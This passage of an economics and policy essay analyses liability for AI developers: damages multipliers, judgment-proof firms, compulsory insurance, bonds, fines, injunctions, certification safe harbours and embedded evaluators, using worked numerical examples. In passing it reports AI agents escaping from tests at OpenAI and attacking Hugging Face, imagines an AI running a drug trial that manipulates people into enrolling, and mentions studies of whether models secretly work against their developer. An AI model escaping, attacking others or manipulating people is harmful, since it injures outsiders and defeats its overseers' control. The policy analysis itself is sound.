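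Galasso and Luo's *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) studied state laws that capped what patients could recover from doctors and hospitals for pain and suffering. Patents for medical devices fell by about 14% in response, and fell most in specialties where patients sue most often, probably because doctors who face lawsuits will pay for devices that reduce mistakes. If the same is true of AI, holding banks and hospitals liable for what their AI agents do would increase demand for monitoring tools. But patents are only a rough measure of safety, and the caps protected the users of the devices rather than the manufacturers.

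The closest parallel to a developer's safety spending comes from industrial pollution, which also injures people who have no contract with the company. In 1998, the US Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent company does not have to pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution merely because it controls the subsidiary. The ruling newly protected parents in parts of the country where courts had applied a broader rule. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), by Pat Akey and Ian Appel, compared plants there with plants elsewhere, before and after the ruling. Toxic emissions rose by 5–9% at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection. These plants appear to have invested less in reducing pollution, and their production did not rise noticeably.

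This is good evidence that companies cut back on protecting outsiders when they expect to pay less for harming them, and that a change in liability can affect spending within a few years. The effect may be a different size for AI developers. American plants must report their toxic emissions every year, and engineers already know how to reduce them, while nobody publishes a comparable figure for the risk from an AI model.

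To measure the effect directly in the AI industry, researchers would compare developers' safety spending before and after a change in liability, using similar developers unaffected by the change as a control group. SB 53 offers a possible comparison because its framework duties apply only above a revenue threshold. But few companies are near the threshold, and those above it differ from those below in many other ways. Spending figures are also scarce, and even OpenAI's estimate of monitoring costs covers only one safeguard at one point in time. Changes in what companies promise would be easier to measure. Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had published before any of the new laws took effect, so repeating the scoring in 2027 would show which companies had started to publish less.

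## When the loss is larger than the developer can pay

Every damages rule so far has assumed that the developer can pay. A developer that can't is judgment-proof. Its victims are not fully compensated, and it has no financial reason to prevent losses that it will never pay for. Steven Shavell's 1986 article *The Judgment Proof Problem* analyses how this weakens precautions.

### How limited assets lower the cut-off

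Suppose again that victims in the worked example trace only one harmful breach in four. With a damages multiplier of four, the award is $266.7m and the cut-off cost is at its efficient level of $20m. But if the developer's assets are worth only $150m, it cannot pay more than that, so its expected payment for a breach, and therefore its cut-off, falls to 0.30 × 0.25 × $150m = $11.25m. Developers whose safeguard costs between $11.25m and $20m leave it out, although it would prevent $20m of expected loss. The efficiency loss is (11.25 − 20)² / 100, or about $0.77m a year.

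The problem grows quickly with the size of the possible harm. In the table, the developer's assets stay at $150m and only the loss that outsiders could suffer changes. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Possible loss | Expected loss the safeguard prevents | Award needed | Developer's cut-off | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 133 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 267 | 11.25 | 0.77 |
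| 200 | 40 | 533 | 11.25 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 2,667 | 11.25 | 131 |

Once the award exceeds $150m, the cut-off stops rising, even though the safeguard becomes more valuable to everyone else as the loss grows. The developer also loses its financial incentive to limit the damage. A switch that stopped an escaped agent early and cut a $1bn loss to $400m would save victims $600m, but the developer would lose $150m either way.

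Shavell found that negligence works better than strict liability when injurers have limited assets, because an injurer that takes enough care avoids liability altogether. Making a developer pay for all harm only after a breach has the same advantage over making it pay whether or not it breaches. If victims trace every loss in the worked example, a developer that always pays needs $100m of assets to have the correct cut-off of $20m, while one that pays only after a breach needs $66.7m, because 0.30 × $66.7m = $20m.

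Limited assets can also make safeguards cheaper for the developer. If harm bankrupts the developer, the money it spent on a safeguard would otherwise have gone to its victims, so the safeguard costs it nothing in that case. Shavell has pointed out that this effect is smaller when the harm is rarer. A 1% chance of bankruptcy reduces the expected cost of the safeguard by only 1%.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI could pay

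In the registration statement it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic also warned that it might be unable to buy cover for some AI-related liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. National Law Review, which quotes the passage, compares the AI insurance market with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies and later sold separate cover for it.

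Such warnings are partly routine. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings at the University of Florida, who says companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they list. Disclosing a risk also helps protect a company if shareholders later sue over it. But other evidence suggests that full insurance is hard to buy. In October 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cited a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had obtained only about $300m of insurance for emerging AI risks, enough to pay the $266.7m award in the worked example once. OpenAI was considering setting aside some of its roughly $60bn of investors' money instead, and Anthropic was already using its own funds towards a $1.5bn settlement.

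Anthropic has become much richer since then. According to the newsletter thezvi, the filing shows $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. In November, Anthropic (2026) priced 956 million new shares at $83 each, or about $79.4bn before fees. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company was raising another $26bn in a private sale. These sums total about $237bn, before subtracting whatever the company has spent since June.

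OpenAI is still private and publishes less about its finances. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI was seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25tn and had told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50bn. Victims cannot collect a valuation, though, and a catastrophe that led to enormous claims would also lower it.

Victims would also have to share the cash with other creditors. Anthropic owes cloud companies around $450bn over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. In an American bankruptcy, accident victims usually rank equally with unsecured suppliers and behind lenders who hold collateral. If a developer with $200bn owed $100bn to victims and $300bn to unsecured suppliers, both groups would receive half of what they were owed.

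Both companies could probably pay for a loss like Hugging Face's, but damages for mass deaths could be far larger. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10m. At $10m each, about 24,000 deaths would use up Anthropic's $237bn. A million deaths would cost $10tn, several times the roughly $1.3tn the company was worth after its first day of trading.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines whether AI companies could pay a $20bn liability, the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay. He thinks several start-ups, including Anthropic, probably could not, though Anthropic might be able to raise more money, and he is unsure about OpenAI. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $2bn then to $81bn by the end of October 2026, so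 his finding no longer fits Anthropic, though it still fits small developers.

### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof developer has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In the worked example, the developer with $150m would need cover for the other $116.7m of the award. A fair premium would be 0.30 × 0.25 × $116.7m = $8.75m a year, and only the victims would benefit. A law can require the developer to insure the full award. If the insurer can see whether the safeguard is running and has no expenses of its own, it charges $20m a year when the safeguard is off and nothing when it is on. The developer's cut-off then returns to $20m, and victims can collect the whole award.

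The scheme works only if the insurer can see whether a developer runs the safeguard. If it charges every developer the same premium, developers save nothing by running the safeguard, so they all leave it out. The efficiency loss is then $4m, about five times the loss with no insurance. Economists call this drop in care moral hazard. The insurer can reduce it by making the developer pay the first $150m of any award. That brings the cut-off back to $11.25m, so the developer is as careful as it was without insurance, and victims are paid in full.

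An insurer needs to know only what the developer did and how much that changes the risk, not the safeguard's cost. It can demand the logs as a condition of coverage, whereas a victim usually has to sue to get them.

So far, insurers have mostly tried to avoid these risks. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Some AI-specific policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude systems the customer cannot explain. An agent that escapes from a test would probably fall outside either kind.

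Price is another obstacle. Insurers told Trout that they might cover up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk for about 6–10% of the sum insured, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects no insurer to offer more than $500m of cover without government intervention. At 10%, $2bn of cover would cost $200m a year. That is about 0.25% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but a start-up with revenue of $100m could not afford it.

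### When insurers make developers more careful

Insurance can make companies more careful, but only if something was already making them careless and the insurer works hard enough to correct it. Trout gives many examples of both success and failure. Car insurers funded crash tests long before the government did. In cyber insurance, some insurers have hired lawyers who help clients bury damaging evidence, which reduces the client's liability without reducing the harm. He thinks clear and strict liability makes burying evidence less attractive, because it leaves less to argue about in court.

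The size and number of policies also affect how closely an insurer examines risks. An insurer that sells thousands of small policies can wait and learn from the claims, but one with $2bn at stake on a single developer can't wait, so it has a reason to send inspectors and study how an accident might happen. Insiders told Trout that policies above about $100m get disproportionate attention. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent pollution has sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for disasters such as oil spills appears to have made them more careful.

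Competition can weaken insurers' efforts to make their clients safer. If one insurer pays for safety research that benefits its clients, a rival can offer those clients a lower premium without paying for it. A single specialised insurer keeps more of the benefit. Mutual insurers, which belong to their policyholders, also have a good incentive to prevent accidents because their owners gain from each one avoided. However, under negligence, a monopoly insurer may prefer low industry standards, since its clients are liable only if they fall below those standards.

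Trout initially thought AI developers take too little care mainly because they are judgment-proof, and was surprised to conclude otherwise. He now puts more weight on the race for market share, the overconfidence of founders, and the fact that safety research benefits competitors who didn't pay for it. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but the leading developers' resources have grown since he wrote, which supports his view at least for losses of that size.

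He recommends that governments require only the few most advanced developers to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes, with at least $2bn of cover. The law would bar insurers from excluding harm from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or from failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use captives, which are insurance companies owned by the business they insure. Governments would encourage developers to form a mutual. If the developers refused, governments would make existing insurers set up a joint pool. He expects little benefit from a broader requirement of about $100m that covered many companies and everyday accidents.

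Trout's employer underwrites AI risks, so his plan would enlarge its market, although the company did not fund the research. The plan relies on insurers judging which developers are safer, which he accepts will be very hard for a new and changing technology. An insurer could still charge more to developers that operate on a larger scale, which would discourage risky activity without rewarding careful work. It could also refuse cover to any developer that lacked a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers do with clients that don't use multi-factor authentication.

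### Bonds

A bond is money that a developer deposits in advance, or has a surety company guarantee, and loses if a specified event occurs. If the law required a $266.7m bond against harm, the developer with $150m would have to raise $116.7m from investors. It would then have enough at stake for a cut-off of $20m. If tying up the extra money cost 5% a year, the bond would cost about $5.8m annually, and some small developers would have to close.

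A bond that the developer loses upon breach, whether or not anyone is hurt, can be much smaller. If the state discovers every missing safeguard, a $20m bond gives the right cut-off, and the developer can afford it. The bond can be this small because a developer that breaches is likely to lose it. However, it suits only commitments that someone can check, and $20m would cover only a fifth of a $100m loss.

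Texas began requiring bonds from oil and gas producers, some of which had gone bankrupt and left polluting wells behind. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that about 6% of producers left the market as soon as the requirement took effect. They were mostly small companies with poor environmental records, and pollution fell. This is encouraging evidence that bonds could work for smaller AI developers. The largest oil producers, which could already pay for their damage, didn't change their output, and the largest AI developers probably wouldn't react much either.

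Economists disagree about whether to require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Trout cites theoretical work that favours asset requirements when the injurer mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance when the injurer mainly controls the size of the harm. Testing a model before release mainly affects the probability, while a switch that stops an escaped agent mainly affects the size.

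### Parent companies and investors

A developer can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose. If it moves its most dangerous tests into a subsidiary with $5m in the bank, victims of those tests can normally collect only from the subsidiary. American courts let them reach the parent when the two companies were not really separate, or when the parent itself took part in the wrongdoing, but they rarely do. Making parents liable for harm their subsidiaries cause would close this gap. Toxic emissions rose after the *Bestfoods* ruling protected parent companies from such liability, which suggests that liability affects spending on safety.

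Legislators could go further and make investors pay. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that each shareholder should owe unpaid damages in proportion to its holding. If the developer that has $150m failed to pay $116.7m of its damages, an investor with 10% of the shares would owe about $11.7m. Investors would then want to know about a developer's safeguards before buying its shares, and would pay less for shares in a careless company.

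Investors often have limited influence over a developer. Anthropic's founders control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while Google and Amazon hold shares without votes. Google and Amazon could not order the company to run a safeguard, though they could refuse to give it more money. If shareholders were liable for what the developer couldn't pay, courts would have to collect from thousands of them, many abroad, and some would sell their shares to people with no money as soon as they heard of trouble.

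### Charging for a catastrophe after a smaller harm

A catastrophe might bankrupt the developer and its insurer, or leave no working courts. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and, when it struggles to recruit participants honestly, manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer serious side effects and sue. The court would award them compensation, plus punitive damages for the risk of uninsurable catastrophe the developer took by training or deploying such a system.

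Suppose that a system could cause a catastrophe costing *U* more than anyone could collect, with a yearly probability of *q*. The yearly probability that it causes a smaller harm that reveals the same danger, and that a court traces to the developer, is *w*. The developer expects to pay for the whole risk if the punitive award is

*D* = *q* × *U* / *w*.

If *U* is $1tn and *q* is 1 in 10,000, the expected uncollectable loss is $100m a year. If *w* is 10%, the award is $100m / 0.10 = $1bn. A safeguard that halved *q* and *w* would save the developer $50m a year in expected punitive damages and reduce the expected uncollectable loss by the same amount.

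If this example had only ten warnings for each catastrophe instead of 1,000, the award would have to be $100bn, which few developers could pay. Weil accepts this limit. He calculates that with 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms of up to 1,000 times the most that a developer could insure, but that with ten they are unlikely to make developers reduce the most extreme risks. He adds that a more capable system might behave well until it could do much more harm, in which case there might be no warning.

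Courts would also have to estimate *q*, which experts dispute. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 would lead to an award of $10bn, and an estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 would lead to an award of $10m. Weil wants safety researchers to develop better methods for estimating such risks. Developers might find it cheaper to prevent the warnings than the catastrophe. If a filter cut the visible incidents to 1% a year and left the catastrophic risk unchanged, the expected payment would fall from $100m to $10m, unless the court noticed and raised the award to $10bn. A developer could also pay the first victims generously to settle before any court examined the wider danger.

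American law is another obstacle. California, like many states, allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so a developer that followed standard practice would usually avoid them. The Supreme Court has let juries consider harm that nearly happened. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld a $10m punitive award on top of $19,000 in compensation, partly because the scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams*, it said that only potential harm to the claimant counts. A participant in the drug trial could hardly claim to have been at risk of losing $1tn. Legislators could replace the punitive award with a payment to the state, which would also avoid giving one injured person $1bn.

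California and New York don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages, and a small developer couldn't pay the award on its own. Weil's proposal is therefore most useful against rich developers whose systems have many small failures before a large one.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s, when American utilities would not build reactors without insurance and insurers would not offer enough. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress required operators to insure themselves and promised government money for losses above that. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, to cover the operators. Operators of large reactors now buy about $500m of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors must contribute up to about $166m per reactor, for a total of roughly $16bn. The law caps liability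 at that total, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay victims the rest.

The insurance part has worked well. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it considers riskier, and its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years, while the best-known government estimate was once in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual accidents showed that the insurers had been closer to the truth. Insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't considered. For example, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge.

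The cap weakens incentives in the same way as limited assets. If a law capped liability at $150m in the worked example, a developer's cut-off would be $11.25m even if it had $237bn. The nuclear cap may also be far below the cost of a serious accident. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20tn, well over $100bn.

Weil and Trout disagree about whether a liability cap would suit AI. Trout thinks a high enough cap would do little harm, because companies and insurers probably don't become much more careful once possible damages pass a certain level. Weil replies that a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. The answer depends on whether developers could still make worthwhile safety improvements once possible damages exceed the cap. If spending another $1bn on research cut the chance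 of a $1tn disaster by one percentage point, it would be worth $10bn to society, but under a $16bn cap it would save the developer at most $160m in expected damages, removing much of its reason to pay for the research.

Congress could rely less on damages because federal regulators tell nuclear operators in detail how to run a plant safely. Weil argues that nobody can yet write equivalent rules for an advanced AI model.

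## Choosing between damages, fines, injunctions and safety rules

A court awards damages after someone suffers a loss. A legislature can act earlier by writing safety rules and fining developers that break them, and a judge can order a developer to do what it promised. These tools require different information and fail in different ways.

### When liability works better than rules

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares liability with safety rules on four factors: who knows more about the risk and the cost of reducing it, whether the company could pay for the harm it might do, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs usually favour liability. Safety rules are better suited to companies that cannot pay or that victims rarely sue.

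There is a strong but incomplete case for liability based on who knows what. Liability lets the developer, which knows what its safeguards cost, decide which ones to use. Weil and Arnold add that courts decide after the harm, when more facts are available, so nobody has to settle today which precautions work. Rules can also go out of date quickly. According to Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, many thresholds based on a model's characteristics would have missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the main training run. But a government knows more than a developer about some dangers. For example, its weapons scientists can probably judge better which biological instructions are dangerous.

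Ball objects that judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first standards, in whatever order cases reached them. This is a good argument against negligence, where the court has to decide how careful a developer should have been. It is weaker against strict liability, where the court only has to measure the harm and find out what caused it.

Anthropic and OpenAI could probably cover a loss like Hugging Face's, but no company could pay for mass deaths. Safety rules therefore make most sense for safeguards against catastrophes and for small developers with dangerous models.

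It is harder to predict whether victims would sue. Weil and Arnold expect that people will usually be able to trace harm from AI, unlike damage from climate change, to a particular system. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this view, since investigators identified the agents. But Hugging Face had noticed the attack, and the agents' owner took a week to recognise the agents as its own. Companies with small losses, or losses that courts refuse to compensate, won't sue even if they know whom to blame.

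Liability is not clearly cheaper to run than inspection. Inspectors need paying every year, while lawsuits cost nothing unless there is harm, but each lawsuit is expensive. Ball reports that about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, a federal scheme that pays people injured by vaccines. If each side in the worked example spent $10m on lawyers whenever a loss followed a breach, their bills would average a little over $3m a year, most of the $4m that the best damages rule is worth. Real bills would be lower because most cases settle. Only about a dozen companies publish safety frameworks, so inspecting all of them might well be cheaper.

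### How a flat fine behaves

The state has to prove a breach to impose a fine, but not a victim's loss or what caused it. The fine's effect on safety spending depends on its size, how often the state discovers the breach, and how many violations it counts. The table shows this, in millions of dollars, for a developer in the worked example that goes a year without its safeguard.

| Fine | Share of violations the state discovers | Cut-off cost | Efficiency loss |
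|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 4 |
| 1 for the year | All | 1 | 3.61 |
| 1 for each month | All | 12 | 0.64 |
| 1 for each of 20 violations | All | 20 | 0 |
| 1 for each of 20 violations | One in four | 5 | 2.25 |
| 1 for each week | All | 50 | 9 |

If a developer is certain to pay a single $1m fine, the loss is (1 − 20)² / 100, or $3.61m, so the fine recovers less than a tenth of what the best rule would. To match ideal damages, the fine has to cost a developer in breach $20m a year on average. The state could charge $20m once, $1m about every 18 days, or about $55,000 a day. If it discovered only a quarter of violations, it would need to charge four times as much.

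How a court counts violations can therefore matter more than the statutory maximum. Under New York's RAISE Act, the maximum fines for seven separate violations would total $1m + 6 × $3m = $19m, which is close to the ideal fine of $20m, the expected loss that the safeguard prevents. If the court treated the whole year as a single violation, the maximum would be $1m, and only developers whose safeguard cost less than that would comply. If California's courts counted each week as a violation, every developer would comply, even one that had to spend $50m to prevent the $20m loss.

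A fine also stays the same when the danger grows. If the possible loss were $1bn, the safeguard would prevent $200m of expected loss, but under a $20m fine the developer would still skip it whenever it cost more than $20m, and society would lose $99m a year as a result. A legislature would need a separate fine for each kind of safeguard, based on the harm that the safeguard prevents.

A $20m fine that is certain to be imposed keeps a developer with only $150m careful, for the same reason a $20m bond does, as long as inspectors can check the commitment often.

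### Using rules and liability together

Patrick Schmitz, in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (2000), shows that combining liability and regulation can work better than either alone when some injurers are richer than others. Suppose the possible loss in the worked example is $200m, victims trace one harmful breach in four, and half of all developers have only $150m. The safeguard now prevents $40m of expected loss. With ideal damages of $533m, rich developers choose correctly, but the others run the safeguard only if it costs them less than $11.25m. The average loss from wrong choices is about $4.1m a year. Requiring everyone to run the safeguard reduces that loss to $1m, which remains because a few developers spend more than $40m on it. Requiring it only of developers that can't show they could pay the $533m, and leaving the rest to damages, reduces the loss to $0.5m.

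Vague legal standards are another reason to combine damages with safety rules. A company unsure what a court will accept may take too little care, a problem that Calfee and Craswell identified. Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson (1990) start from this problem in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. A clear minimum rule can correct it, and they conclude that the minimum should be lower when liability also applies than when the rule stands alone. For example, a regulator could require developers to monitor the riskiest half of sessions, and the prospect of damages could lead those with cheap monitors to do more.

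This works only if a developer that obeys the rule can still lose in court. If compliance were a complete defence, no developer would have a financial reason to do more than the rule requires.

A regulator that can't see compliance costs can also let developers sort themselves. Suppose it offers each developer in the worked example two options:

- **Close inspection.** The developer runs the safeguard, pays $1m a year for inspectors to check it, and owes no damages.
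- **Greater liability.** Nobody inspects. If the system causes a loss, courts presume that the safeguard was missing, and the developer pays the causal share of $66.7m.

Under the second option, a developer without the safeguard expects to pay 0.30 × $66.7m = $20m, so it chooses inspection if its safeguard costs less than $19m. That is the right cut-off when inspection costs $1m. A developer gains nothing by running the safeguard without inspection, because it would still expect to pay 0.10 × $66.7m, or about $6.7m, in damages. Only 38% of developers need inspecting, and the regulator never has to learn anyone's costs. The regulator should offer the second option only to developers that can prove they could pay the $66.7m, or $266.7m if victims traced only one harmful breach in four.

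A regulator may be too friendly to the industry to run such a scheme well. Yolande Hiriart and David Martimort, in *How Much Discretion for Risk Regulators?* (2012), study an agency that understands the danger better than the legislature but favours companies more. They find that the legislature should give the agency wide discretion when companies can pay for most of the harm, and limit its choices when they can't. This is a reason to write the main requirements for the largest AI risks into the statute.

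### Ordering a developer to keep its promise

Damages cannot undo the theft of a model or the spread of instructions for making a pathogen once thousands of people have copied them. An injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, can prevent such harm if it comes in time. A court can also order a party to perform its contract, which is called specific performance. In the worked example, the safeguard costs a developer at most $50m. Once the possible loss reaches $250m, the safeguard prevents at least $50m of expected loss, so a court should order every developer to use it. A judge who knows the maximum cost doesn't need to know any particular developer's costs.

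Courts make injunctions hard to get. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court required a claimant to show an injury that money cannot repair, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest favour an injunction. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), it held that for an injunction before trial the injury must be likely, not merely possible. A claimant who feared a 1% chance of catastrophe would struggle to pass that test, even though the expected harm might be enormous. A legislature could relax these requirements for suits by public authorities.

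A judge also has to be able to tell whether the developer is obeying an injunction. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), a supermarket chain had closed a loss-making shop in Sheffield despite promising in its lease to keep it open. The House of Lords refused to make it reopen, partly because the courts might have had to rule repeatedly on whether it was running the shop properly. A judge can check once whether a developer has published a Risk Report or deleted a model, but an order to monitor every session for a year could require repeated rulings. Courts can have experts do the checking, however. Under its 2002 antitrust settlement with the US government, Microsoft paid for a committee of three technical experts who had access to its source code and checked its compliance.

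Orders are harshest on a developer whose costs turn out to be high. Suppose a city that bears the whole loss in the worked example has a contract for the safeguard. The developer then discovers that it will cost $45m to prevent $20m of expected loss. If the city can get an order, the developer must either spend the $45m or pay the city to release it. If they settle halfway between the two sums, the developer pays $32.5m for a breach that costs the city $20m. A developer that foresees this will charge more or promise less. When the potential victims are strangers, nobody can release the developer, and it has to spend the $45m. The Lords gave a similar reason for refusing an order against the supermarket, whose losses from reopening could have far exceeded the landlord's losses from the closure.

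An American court can soften an injunction by changing it later if circumstances have changed significantly, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County* (1992), or by letting the defendant pay a sum set by the court to end it. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), dust from a cement plant worth more than $45m had done $185,000 of permanent damage to its neighbours. New York's highest court ordered the plant to stop, but only until it paid them that sum. This prevents the neighbours from demanding millions to lift the injunction, though it requires the court to measure the harm, which is the main difficulty with damages. Courts should not allow such buyouts for promises that protect people's lives.

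A court order doesn't help if nobody outside the company knows about the breach in time. Outsiders who might have gone to court over the escapes at OpenAI learned of them only after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Safe harbours for certified developers

Ball proposes a safe harbour from some lawsuits for developers of advanced AI. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose to have one of these bodies certify and audit them every year. Certified developers would not be liable in tort when customers misused their models to harm others. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier withdrew its approval.

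He compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners don't pay when a caller commits fraud. He argues that intelligence contributes to almost everything people do, so making its suppliers pay for every foreseeable misuse would leave few suppliers. He also fears that claimants will sue whoever has the most money. If a Chinese start-up built an agent on Anthropic's model and the agent caused harm, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it was to blame.

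His proposal is narrower than its critics sometimes suggest. Developers would remain liable when a model they were using internally escaped and attacked someone, so Hugging Face would keep any claim it has. He also offers weaker versions, such as removing the protection from liability for incidents that cause more than $500m of damage. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have begun to impose liability at the same level, according to *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Mehta Stein and Harris, 2025).

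Ball's scheme resembles the choice between inspection and liability and works under the same condition. If the certifier checks that a promised safeguard is running, the developer doesn't need the threat of damages to run it. The scheme can fail for precautions the certifier hasn't thought of. Suppose one of these costs $12m and prevents $20m of expected harm from misuse. A developer liable for the misuse would adopt it, but a certified developer, shielded from liability, would skip it to save the $12m, and society would lose a net $8m. Weil and Arnold warn that this could happen often while nobody knows which precautions work. They would let companies cite good practice as evidence of reasonable care, which negligence law already allows.

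Competition between certifiers creates another problem, since lenient ones may attract more clients. Ball suggests that the government could cancel a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of all its clients, so careful companies would avoid lax certifiers. He admits that this is a blunt penalty. Officials might hesitate to use it if it would expose half the industry to lawsuits at once.

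The California Legislature considered a much broader version in 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the bill as giving near-total immunity for injury and property damage caused by certified AI, unless the misconduct was intentional. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system, uses it anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer. The bill would also have discouraged companies from looking for faults, because knowing about them might make the harm look intentional.

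Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers, and Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal. Consumer lawyers and child-safety groups opposed the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to unclear terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies.

The bill's author then agreed to replace immunity with a presumption that certified developers had taken due care, which a victim could rebut with evidence. Successive bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators later removed the presumption too. According to CIO Dive, Governor Gavin Newsom signed the remaining bill on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors.

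The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no safe harbour. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. The company being assessed may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, and failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself make anyone liable.

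The worked example shows roughly how much these changes mattered. Suppose a developer in breach owes the causal share. If certification blocked every claim and the certifier never checked the safeguard, the cut-off would be zero and the loss $4m. If a presumption halved victims' chances of winning, the cut-off would be $10m and the loss $1m. If an audit counted only as relevant evidence and cut their chances by a tenth, the cut-off would be $18m and the loss $0.04m. The real effects on victims' chances are unknown, but the final version weakens incentives much less than the original would have. It may also reassure careful developers that overspend because they fear a court will make a mistake.

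In August, the software industry group BSA argued that policymakers should establish where independent verification is necessary before regulating those who perform it.

### Outside evaluators

Ball and Weil disagree about safe harbours, but both put their names to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which calls for rigorous outside assessment of leading AI companies. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees.

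In October Anthropic gave employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they have company laptops and access to internal tools, and that METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomes the step but doubts that six people can audit the company, because he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with its paperwork.

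OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. The newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company and whether it would notice. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

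These evaluators could supply much of the evidence that claimants lack, including whether a monitor was running and how hard the testers tried. They are less likely to learn what a safeguard costs, but a court that bases damages on harm doesn't need to know that. Suppose their reports raised the share of harmful breaches that victims could trace from one in four to one in two. The damages multiplier would fall from four to two, and the award in the worked example from $266.7m to $133.3m. A developer with $150m could pay that, so its cut-off would return to $20m. The extra damages would also be no larger than the compensation, which would make them easier to defend in an American court.

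The evaluators' independence is uncertain, however. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has called for a ban on such commercial ties. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. According to a CNBC report republished in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Since the arrangements are voluntary, a company could also end them if victims began using the evaluators' reports to win cases.

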